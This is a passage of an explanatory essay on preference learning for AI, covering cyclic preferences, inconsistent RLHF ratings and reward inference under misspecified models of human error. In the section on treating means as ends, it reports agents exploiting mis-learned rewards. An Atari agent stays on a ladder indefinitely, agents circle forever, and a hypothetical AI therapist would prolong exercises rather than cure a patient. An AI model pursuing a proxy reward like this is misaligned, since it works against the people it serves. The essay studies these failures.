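The result also depends on which comparisons the learner sees. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if preferences form a cycle and the dataset leaves out one pair, the learned reward ranks the options in a definite order. Without the comparison of apple and carrot, the learner would put apple first and carrot last, and predict that she picks apple over carrot 69% of the time, when she actually does so 40% of the time. Leaving out a different pair would put a different cake first.

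Collecting some comparisons more often than others can be enough to do this. If she compared apple with carrot a tenth as often as the other pairs, the learner would still rank apple first and predict that it beats carrot about 65% of the time. Whoever decided which comparisons to collect would have unintentionally determined which option ranked first.

### Whether people really have cyclic preferences

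Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that he could produce consistent and predictable intransitivities under specified conditions. One of his tasks used simple lotteries for money. He attributed the intransitivities to a shortcut that some people use when options differ in more than one respect.

Suppose lottery P offers a 30% chance of £5, Q a 35% chance of £4.50 and R a 40% chance of £4. When choosing between two lotteries, a man takes the bigger prize if the probabilities differ by five percentage points or less, and the better chance if they differ by more. He will choose P over Q and Q over R, but R over P. A learner given this rule could predict every choice, because none of them is random.

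The dispute over Tversky's evidence is mainly about how to recognise a cycle in people who don't always choose the same way. Tversky proposed counting a person as preferring x to y if she chooses x at least half the time. By this standard, the woman with the three cakes is intransitive.

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) objected that such percentages don't show that a person's preferences are cyclic. They proposed a mixture model in which a person always has a transitive ranking, but the ranking varies from one occasion to another. Suppose the woman's ranking on any given day is equally likely to be apple–berry–carrot, berry–carrot–apple or carrot–apple–berry. Two of the three rankings put apple above berry, two put berry above carrot, and two put carrot above apple. She will therefore make each of these choices about 67% of the time, even though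 her ranking is transitive every day.

There is a limit to what the mixture can explain. Any ranking of three cakes agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "apple beats berry", "berry beats carrot" and "carrot beats apple". Averaged over all her rankings, the three probabilities must therefore satisfy

1 ≤ P(apple over berry) + P(berry over carrot) + P(carrot over apple) ≤ 2.

A mixture of transitive rankings could produce her three probabilities of 60%, which add up to 1.8, but not three probabilities of 70%, which would add up to 2.1.

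In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter and his co-authors reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people or animals, and concluded that the data from many of these studies are consistent with transitive preferences. Later research has mostly supported this conclusion. Ranyard and Taylor write in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky but more recent work cast doubt on the evidence from his lottery task. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists several failed attempts to reproduce his pattern. A 2025 review, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce.

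However, the mixture model is a lenient test, since a cycle passes it as long as no option is chosen over the next more than two-thirds of the time. The reanalysis shows that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weaker than it looked, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are transitive.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by asking all three questions within a few minutes. If the woman has one ranking for the whole afternoon, her answers will never form a cycle unless she slips. If each answer is independent and has a 60% chance of being her more common choice, they will form a cycle 28% of the time, 21.6% in one direction (0.6³) and 6.4% in the other (0.4³). To allow for slips, the experimenter would also have to repeat some questions and see how often her answers disagree.

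A single score is wrong in either case, because random slips around one fixed ranking would not produce a lasting 60% cycle. Over enough comparisons, she would choose the higher-ranked cake more often in every pair. But a helpful robot should treat the two cases differently. If her ranking varies from day to day, the robot can ask which cake she wants today, but if her preferences are cyclic, her answer depends on which two cakes the robot mentions.

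### Models that allow cycles

Some AI researchers have replaced the single score with models that can represent a cycle. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues split a preference between two answers into a ranking part and a cyclic part:

s(i, j) = [r(i) − r(j)] + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Here s is the log-odds that a person prefers answer i to answer j. The first part is the usual difference in rewards. In the second, each answer has a list of coordinates, v, and the matrix W combines the two lists so that swapping the answers reverses the sign.

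In the simplest case, the coordinates place each option on a circle. If the three cakes are equally spaced around it, each can beat the next, as in rock, paper, scissors. Setting the strength of the cyclic part to about 0.47 gives log-odds of 0.41 for each neighbouring pair, so the model predicts all three 60% figures exactly.

An earlier method, the General Preference Model, used only the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of coordinates, there are some cycles it cannot represent together with an option that beats every member. If the woman liked a chocolate cake better than the other three, for example, a single circle could not represent her preferences. Their combined model can, by giving the chocolate cake a higher reward. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model improved on both the single-score model and the General Preference Model,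 by 1.23% in the example they highlight.

A model that correctly predicts a cycle of preferences doesn't show which cake to buy. One approach, based on the Nash equilibrium from game theory, is to look for a policy that no alternative beats on average. For the three cakes, that policy is to pick one at random with equal probability.

Pásztor and colleagues propose giving a sequence of answers instead. A "Leader" gives the first answer, and a "Follower" sees it and gives the answer most likely to be preferred to it. Suppose the woman's ranking today is one of the three in the mixture above. Picking at random each time gives her favourite within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. The Follower moves round the cycle, so it reaches her favourite within two tries 67% of the time and always within three. In Pásztor and colleagues' own example, the cycle comes from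 pooling people with different rankings, but the arithmetic is the same.

Pásztor and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on more than 11,000 dialogues that people had rated. The Follower's answers beat those of an ordinary RLHF model 66% of the time and those of a Nash-based model 60% of the time, as judged by a learned preference model, not a person. The Follower also had the advantage of a second attempt. They acknowledge that their method depends on an accurate model of people's preferences and does not yet involve the user between attempts.

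Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, distinguish preference cycles that come from inconsistent rankings on a single criterion from those that come from combining several criteria into one score. They have the judge assess each criterion separately and look for a policy that does well against similar policies even on its worst criterion. Separating the criteria reduced the cycles but did not eliminate them. Their judges were language models, so we can learn little from the result about how often people's preferences are cyclic.

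None of these methods settles whether a cycle is worth respecting. The man with the lotteries may see his three choices side by side and decide that his shortcut led him to choose wrongly, in which case a model that reproduced his cycle perfectly would also reproduce his mistake.

### Why someone gives two different answers

A cycle or a contradiction can have several causes, and each calls for a different response. The table lists six causes, each with an observation that would point to it.

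| Cause | At the cake counter | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | She means to take fruit but picks up the wrong box | Repeated choices disagree now and then, in no particular direction |
| Systematic bias | She takes whatever is at eye level | Swapping the positions or rewording the question shifts her choice predictably |
| Real change of mind | She went off cake in January | Her choices agree with one another before January and after it, and she stands by the later ones |
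| Unrecorded context | She buys cake on Mondays because her sister visits | Her choices become predictable once the learner records the visits |
| Incomplete preference | She cannot rank her grandmother's favourite cake against the fruit her doctor recommends | She hesitates, and a small discount on either does not settle it |
| No preference at all | She scores the shop's paper bags 40 one day and 90 the next | She takes a "no opinion" option if there is one, and her scores predict nothing else she does |

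An incomplete preference can look like indifference, because in both cases she may choose either option. If she were indifferent between the cake and the fruit, taking ten pence off the cake would be enough to make her choose it. But if she cannot compare them, she may still choose either, because the discount makes the cake a better buy than before without making it better than the fruit.

Random error can also look like having no preference. Suppose a woman clearly prefers one of two options but picks the other by mistake 10% of the time. If she faces the same choice twice, she will pick the same option both times with a probability of 82%, which is the chance that both choices are right (0.9²) plus the chance that both are mistakes (0.1²). For someone who picks at random, the probability is 50%.

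The most charitable explanation for inconsistent choices is that the record leaves out their context. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) argues that preferences always depend on specific conditions and can look contradictory out of context. It adds that cyclic preferences need not be irrational, because someone may rank apple and berry cake differently when carrot cake is also on offer. But a learner still has to test the context it proposes. For example, the sister's visits explain the Monday cake only if the woman buys fruit on a Monday when her sister is away.

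No test of this kind completely separates bias from context, because in both cases a circumstance affects her choices in a predictable way. The difference is whether the circumstance is a good reason for the choice. Most people would count the sister's visit as a good reason and the height of the shelf as a bad one. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that judgement a normative assumption.

### Answers from people with no opinion

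People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions correlated weakly with their own answers to the same questions at another time. He concluded that many of them had no stable attitude for the survey to measure, and he called their answers non-attitudes. Later researchers suggested that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option changes survey results dramatically. Even well-informed people can give non-attitudes, since anyone may face a question they have never considered.

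A constructed preference is different, because the person does have relevant views. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options and build a preference from whatever considerations come to mind. If the cake buyer is asked whether she would like a weekly fruit delivery, she may think of her health and say yes. If the question mentions the cost, she may think of her budget and say no instead. Both answers reflect things she cares about, but she had no preference about fruit deliveries until she was asked.

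This undermines the idea that a learner is measuring preferences that already exist. More answers to the first question would give a more precise estimate of what people say when they are thinking about health, but would not show how they weigh health against cost.

### Contradictory ratings in chatbot data

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these problems affect RLHF. They sort annotators' ratings into four types: non-attitudes, which contain no information about values; constructed preferences, which contain some; measurement artefacts, where the rating process has failed; and genuine preferences, which may still be only partly formed.

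The researchers looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
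|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Neither headline figure measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. In the rest, the prompt or the answer was at least slightly different and may have deserved a different score. An appendix to the paper gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. That rate is almost the same for identical prompts as for loosely similar ones, which suggests that much of the variation comes from something other than the prompts, such as the answers people were scoring.

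The PluriHarms figure seems to count some sensible judgements as inconsistent. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers considered only three of the pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they thought one request was worse and expected people to rate it as more harmful. Annotators scored that request more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, which seem to be among the 240 labelled "inconsistent". Without them, the rate would be about 20%.

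The three equivalent pairs give a cleaner result, with the same annotator's two scores differing by more than 15 points about 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator scored two wordings of the same dangerous technical request 100 and 0.

These pairs also show when averaging helps. When annotators scored two versions of a question about how researchers find weaknesses in software, 22% gave them scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the two versions of the dangerous request, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Recruiting more annotators would not remove that 15-point difference, because people found one wording more harmful than the other.

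### Sorting the contradictions by cause

To study instability over time, the researchers used the 44 pairs of PRISM ratings in which an annotator had scored the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt twice. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. They also judged what kind of response each pair represented.

| Type | Cases | Example of one annotator's scores | Proposed treatment |
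|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A chatbot that merely repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
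| Genuine preference | 1 (2%) | A chatbot agreeing with a user's political opinion: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The explanations are plausible. The Kanye West answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. It is hard to imagine someone with a stable preference giving the same greeting both 10 and 100.

The sample of 44 cases is small, and the cases are not all independent. One annotator gave the same greeting three different scores, which makes three conflicting pairs and could account for three of the 25 non-attitudes. The researchers chose only pairs with conflicting scores, so the 57% is a share of contradictions, not of all ratings. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently and that they could not observe what the annotators were thinking. For example, the annotator who scored the greeting may have compared it with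 different replies each time, in which case the conflict would come from unrecorded context.

The classification also gives little support to the paper's claim that these failures are common in judgements about values. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, similar pleasantries or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, and the researchers classed three as constructed preferences and one as genuine. They used the type of content to help classify the cases, which partly explains why the two match so closely. Developers could avoid most of the non-attitudes in this sample by not asking people to score greetings out of 100.

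### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on what is harmful. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in random groups of the same annotator's scores, and classed annotators with a low ratio as consistent.

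The more consistent half of annotators rated requests as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. In a simulation with panels of five annotators, removing the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not screen for inconsistency in advance.

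But this measure does not involve repeated questions. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy questions 88, 90, 90, 91 and 92, while another scores them 5, 10, 40, 85 and 95 because some are innocent and others sinister. The second annotator may be judging more carefully, but she is likely to count as less consistent. She also gives a lower average score. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore come from how the researchers measured inconsistency.

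According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Any selection of annotators seems to change some verdicts, especially with panels of five. The simulation does not show that the more consistent half's verdicts are closer to what people value.

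Nobody has yet tested whether filtering ratings this way produces a better reward model or a better chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

### Whether a better model of noise would be enough

Engineers could respond that they already have tools to handle inconsistent answers. A reward model can estimate how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each item is, instead of assuming the same random error for everyone. It could then give less weight to the person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100, without anyone having to decide whether she had an attitude towards it.

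Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but reply that the four types of response need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some if the learner accounts for the wording. Treating both as degrees of noise loses that difference. They add that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to errors that mostly go in one direction, and that inconsistent annotators in their data were more lenient.

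The first part of the reply is more convincing. Their evidence for leniency depends on the questionable measure of inconsistency, and an engineer can add a term for leniency to a noise model. But the engineer cannot tell from one rating per item whether a low score reflects a firm opinion, a slip or the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that some variation is useful. They think developers can defensibly treat a person's preference for answer A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference and train on it.

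Both sides therefore need datasets in which people answer the same question more than once, and most RLHF datasets have no such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't answer from memory. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify extreme cases. With 20 repeated choices between two answers, someone with the 10% slip rate described earlier would agree with herself about 16 times. Someone choosing at random would agree with herself at least that often only about 0.6% of the time. But for a person who agrees with herself 65% of the time, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

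Developers also cannot distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference just by repeating a question, since both can produce different answers on different occasions. They would need to vary the wording as well. Even then, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would pass both checks, and her ratings would mislead a developer who meant "informative".

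## Modelling human error to recover the preference behind it

A developer who knew that an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" could allow for it when using her ratings. Researchers have tried to do the same for errors that most people make. They build a model of a particular error into the planner, then look for the preferences that would produce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the model of the error has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. The method also doesn't help with non-attitudes, because there is no preference to recover.

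### A choice that reverses as it gets closer

In the usual formula for hyperbolic discounting, which may explain why the Amsterdam office workers planned to eat fruit and then took chocolate, a reward r that arrives after a delay d has a present value of

value = r / (1 + kd),

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, delays are in days, and a woman can have either 5 units of something or 10 units three days later.

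| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 5 units | Value of the 10 units | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.71 | the larger |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | neither |
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | the smaller |

Under exponential discounting, by contrast, each day of waiting reduces a reward's value to her by the same proportion. Three extra days therefore always reduce it by the same share, so a preference she has ten days ahead will still hold on the day.

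Suppose a learner sees her make this choice ten times, five times well in advance and five times on the day. She takes the larger reward five times and the smaller five times. A learner that assumes her errors are random estimates the difference in their value to her as ln(5/5) = 0 and concludes that she doesn't care which she gets.

A learner that knows about hyperbolic discounting can do much better with the same ten choices. She takes the smaller reward on the day, so the larger one must be worth less than 4 times as much to her. She chooses the larger one ten days ahead, so it must be worth more than 14/11 (about 1.27) times as much. The true ratio of 2 lies between these limits. The learner can work out which reward she values more without knowing k, because the lower limit, (1 + 13k)/(1 + 10k), is above 1 for any positive k.

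This treats her impatience as the error and r as what she wants. But if she takes the 5 units because she doubts that the 10 will arrive, or because her rent is due, her choice on the day may be sensible.

### Two walks to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) built hyperbolic discounting into a learner that observes simulated people walking around a small grid to find somewhere to eat. The numbers above can describe one such walk, in which a doughnut shop worth 5 is ten steps away and a vegetarian café worth 10 is three steps further along the same street.

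Alice is what economists call naive, meaning she expects her future self to weigh options as she does now. She sets off for the café because, at that point, it is worth 0.71 to her and the doughnut shop 0.45. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the café 2.5, so she goes in.

Beth has the same tastes and impatience, but she is "sophisticated", which means she correctly predicts that she would give in. She therefore takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. If this route gets her to the café in 16 steps, it is worth 10/17, or about 0.59, when she sets out, which is more than the 0.45 she could expect from ending up with doughnuts.

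In the formal model, Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict their own later choices. Both need these predictions to add up the discounted rewards they expect from each action. Alice predicts her later choices as if the rewards will still be as far off as they are now. Beth predicts each later choice with the delay reset to zero, because the temptation will be immediate by then.

The learner starts with a large set of possible people. They differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, how impatient and erratic they are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent over time. The learner calculates how likely each one would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each is the person being observed. This lets it infer beliefs, biases and preferences together.

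From Alice's route, the learner infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. Beth's route is more ambiguous when it also passes a closed noodle shop, so the learner keeps both the possibility that she was avoiding doughnuts and the possibility that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

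Evans and colleagues also gave the learner three trips by one person, who went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by Beth's route. The learner assigned a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A learner without a model of temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

The researchers compared these inferences with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation the most plausible explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation the most plausible explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, as the model also predicted.

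The comparison for the three trips is weaker. Of 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which Evans and colleagues present as similar to the model's 59%. Their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. The result suggests that many people do more than count visits, but it hardly shows that their judgements match the model's.

### When a mistake gives more away

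The optimist in *Human irrationality* who risked falling into a hole revealed her preference through her mistake. The paper gives a similar example about driving. A driver who plans well ahead merges into the next lane in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by going off the road if she cares a lot about speed but merges normally if she cares less, so a learner can tell from her driving which preference she has.

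*Human irrationality* measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing someone's policy reduces uncertainty about their rewards. The researchers used four possible reward functions, so a learner began with an uncertainty of ln 4, or about 1.39. Watching simulated drivers who planned seven steps ahead reduced this by only 0.004, compared with about 0.70 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, which is roughly the same as narrowing four possibilities to two (ln 2 ≈ 0.69).

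Even random errors can help a learner infer how strong a preference is. A woman who never errs will buy cake every evening whether she likes it slightly or enormously more than fruit. If she makes Boltzmann errors and the learner somehow knows β, it can work out how much more she likes cake from the share of evenings on which she buys it.

The researchers simulated eight kinds of error in small artificial worlds. For seven of them, a learner with the correct model of the error could learn more about a person's preferences at some degree of error than if the person were perfectly rational. The exception was a bias in how people perceive the size of gains and losses. But this comparison used the most informative degree of each error, and many other degrees made inference harder. So although biases can be informative, the simulations do not establish whether people's actual biases are.

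In the same simulations, a learner that assumed random errors when the simulated person had a systematic bias could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a large one further off, and the learner infers that she doesn't much want the large one. The researchers set the learner's penalty as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the truth. With four possibilities, a learner that ignores her behaviour gives the truth 25% and gets a penalty of 1.39. If it is instead so confident in a wrong answer that it gives the truth only 5%, the penalty rises to 3.0.

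More encouragingly, the learner often did not need an exact model of the person's errors. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of error but the wrong degree inferred preferences better than one that assumed random errors. It even did better when it assumed a different form of short-sightedness from the one the person had.

### How much a small mistake in the model matters

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, so the method is useful only if an approximately correct model leads to approximately correct conclusions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result that suggests it may not and another that gives conditions under which it will.

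The discouraging result applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. It holds for any set of observed actions, any model of how people choose, and any margin of error in that model, however small. There is always a possible person who fits the model to within that margin, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but whose rewards the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

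An invented example shows how this can happen. A woman cuts herself a slice of cake that weighs 103.2718 grams, and the learner reasonably assumes that people who like cake cut bigger slices. But suppose that people who hate cake, and only they, have a strange fascination with slices of exactly that weight, to within a billionth of a billionth of a gram. The fascination makes them a billion times more likely to cut one. Such slices are still so rare that a model without the fascination predicts everyone's behaviour almost perfectly. Yet her slice makes it far more likely that she hates cake, while the learner infers from its size that she likes it.

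Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, because the strange behaviour has to coincide with exactly the actions in the data. Their encouraging result rules them out by requiring behaviour to respond smoothly to reward. Under that condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, and is zero when the two match. The constant c reflects how strongly behaviour responds to changes in reward. Halving D halves the upper limit on the error, so improving the model is worthwhile.

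The condition roughly means that as a reward grows, an action that has become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Beth violates this condition. If doughnuts are worth less than 2.5 to her, she can walk past the shop, so she takes the short route to the café. If they are worth between 2.5 and about 6.5, she takes the detour. Above 6.5, she takes the short route again, this time to eat doughnuts. The guarantee therefore does not cover a person who manages her own temptations.

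Hong and colleagues' own navigation example breaks the condition. They warn that someone who relies on the guarantee where it doesn't hold could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

In one experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were skilled pilots would misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers changed the learner's model of the players in stages, from a nearly perfect pilot to an imitation of the real players, and its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

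This is good evidence that small errors in the model need not be disastrous. But the learner had to infer only one number, and every change to the model moved it directly towards the correct answer. Researchers who study a real bias don't know which changes would do that.

Two papers by Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines exactly when a learner can tolerate a wrong model of behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that, for a very wide class of models, even an arbitrarily small error removes all guarantees, whether the error is in the observed policy or in the assumptions about how people discount the future or how the world responds to their actions.

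A made-up loan shows how a small error about discounting can matter. Suppose a learner assumes that a woman discounts the future by 2% per step. It could also assume that entering a certain shop gives her 980 units of reward and that leaving one step later takes away 1,000. At that discount rate, the later loss is worth 980 when she enters, so the two cancel and the loan doesn't affect her behaviour. The learner therefore can't rule it out by watching her. But if she really discounts by 1%, the loss is worth 990, and a robot using this reward function would calculate that every visit harms her by 10 units, or by 10,000 if the loan were a thousand times larger.

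A learner that favours simple reward functions would probably never invent such a loan. Skalse and Abate's result concerns what a learner can guarantee, while Hong and colleagues study its average error. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward function, which rules out the loan. The results are compatible, and together they suggest that a designer needs both a good model of human error and further assumptions about which reward functions are plausible.

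### Treating a means as an end

People also choose things for their consequences. When the cake buyer takes fruit on a Thursday, she may enjoy it, or she may dislike it and eat it for her health. If she enjoys it, a helpful robot should buy more fruit. If she is eating it for her health, the robot might do better to find a healthier cake.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can ruin the result. Its example has three states, which one can picture as days in the life of a woman whose favourite band rarely tours. Most days are ordinary and worth 0 to her. On any ordinary day, she has a 1% chance of being able to queue for tickets, which is unpleasant and worth −1. The next day she can go to the concert, which is worth 200, and then return to ordinary life, or she can stay in the queue for as long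 as she likes.

If she always queues and then goes to the concert, she averages about 1.95 units a day. If she stays in the queue forever, she averages −1, the worst possible result. Suppose a robot runs her life and wrongly believes that a day of queuing is worth 2 to her instead of −1. It calculates that staying in the queue earns 2 a day and going to concerts earns about 1.98, so it keeps her in the queue permanently.

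The robot could easily make this mistake, because a day in the queue is valuable for the concert it leads to. Counting that future value, being in the queue is worth 195 units more than being at home on an ordinary day, almost as much as the 198 for being at the concert itself. If the robot's reward function is 98% true reward and 2% this forward-looking value, it will assign queuing a reward of about 2.9.

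Marklund and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, if the final reward is large enough and the chance to pursue it rare enough. They identify a situation as dangerous when the thing people want is rarely available and the way to it includes an unrewarding step where a machine can linger.

They also show how the standard way of learning rewards from comparisons can produce the confusion. It assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it, but someone who watches a very short clip may judge it mainly by what they expect to happen next. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and consider everything that will follow, the learned reward equals the forward-looking value, apart from a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. The clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their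 contractors lasted one or two seconds.

Something like this happened in a 2018 study of Atari games, which Marklund and colleagues discuss. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People's feedback had made reaching the top of the ladder seem rewarding in itself, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. In a more serious hypothetical case, an AI therapist for obsessive–compulsive disorder learns from transcripts of good therapy, in which patients practise resisting a compulsion for about a minute at first, then for longer. A system that valued those short exercises for their own sake might repeat them forever, because curing the patient would end them.

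A developer who saw an agent stuck on a ladder would fix the problem, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the agent may then get stuck at a later step. Rewarding steps towards a goal can also speed up learning, and it does much less damage where a machine can't stay at one step. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict to fit real reward models. The obvious remedy is a model of choice that includes what people expect to happen next, but the queue example shows that such a model would have to be very accurate.

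People may also judge a clip by how well the person in it acted. Suppose one driver starts in deep mud and gets out as well as anyone could, but loses 10 units of reward. Another starts on a clear road, dawdles, and loses 3. A viewer who adds up rewards prefers the second clip, but one who judges by regret may prefer the first, because that driver could not have done better.

In 2024, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues studied what happens when a learner mistakes judgements of this kind for rewards. It then learns a score of zero for the best action in each situation and a negative score for every other action. Using these scores as rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best. But Marklund and colleagues report that Knox's team found agents did badly when the learned scores were only approximately right. One reason is that if an error gives driving in circles a score of 0.01 per lap instead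 of a negative score, an agent can earn more by circling for ever than by arriving.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Most of these models assume that the person already knows what she wants, but a new subscriber to a film service may watch a few documentaries before finding out that she prefers thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, co-authored by Stuart Russell, examines what an observer could learn from her choices under two assumptions about how those choices improve.

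One assumption is that she has "no regret", which means that the average gap between her choices and the best single choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find her favourite by guessing whatever she watched last. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most one unit more than hers. But her favourite is all the observer can be sure of learning. Someone who watches only thrillers may hate comedies or like everything equally, and her choices would look the same.

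The other is the Boltzmann version described earlier, in which her estimates of what she likes approach the truth. How often she watches comedies and documentaries then shows how much she likes them. If 60% of the films she watches are thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, and β is 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. The paper proves that an observer's estimates from these running percentages will approach her true rewards, even though the percentages include her early mistakes.

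The approach may be slow. If the errors in her own estimates add up to no more than √t after t films, her average error could be as high as 0.1 after 100 films, and it would take 10,000 films to guarantee an average of 0.01 or less. The approach also requires the observer to know β, and its guarantee is weakest when she rarely watches some kinds of film.

Both versions assume that her true tastes stay the same while she discovers them. If watching thrillers gives her a taste for thrillers, there is no fixed reward function for her estimates to approach. In 2020, Russell named changing preferences as one of the two main difficulties, and this model does not address it.

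### Whether language models know how people err

Designers could use a language model instead of writing out every human error by hand, but only if the model correctly predicts how people err. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, using models from 2024, now several generations old. They used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

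When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gamble a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff). People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

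The contrast between 0.94 and 0.48 somewhat exaggerates the problem. GPT-4o gave one definite answer for each gamble, while the human data were percentages, which cannot match a yes-or-no rule as closely. Departing from expected value isn't always a mistake either, since a person may reasonably prefer a guaranteed $5 to a gamble with a higher average payoff. The correlation of 0.61 better measures how well the model predicted people, and it leaves a lot of the variation in their choices unexplained.

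Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer what people liked from 47 observed choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. However, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people, too, interpret others' choices as more rational than they are, so a model could agree with human judges because it makes the same mistake. The same worry applies to the experiments by Evans and colleagues, who used human judgement as their standard and listed finding an alternative as a priority.

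Some later models made a similar error in a different task. In an experiment described by HSE University, Dmitry Dagaev and three colleagues had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both from 2025), play Guess the Number. Players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If the others all work this out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero. A player who overestimates the others' reasoning therefore guesses too low. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the models assumed that people were far more rational and strategic than they are.

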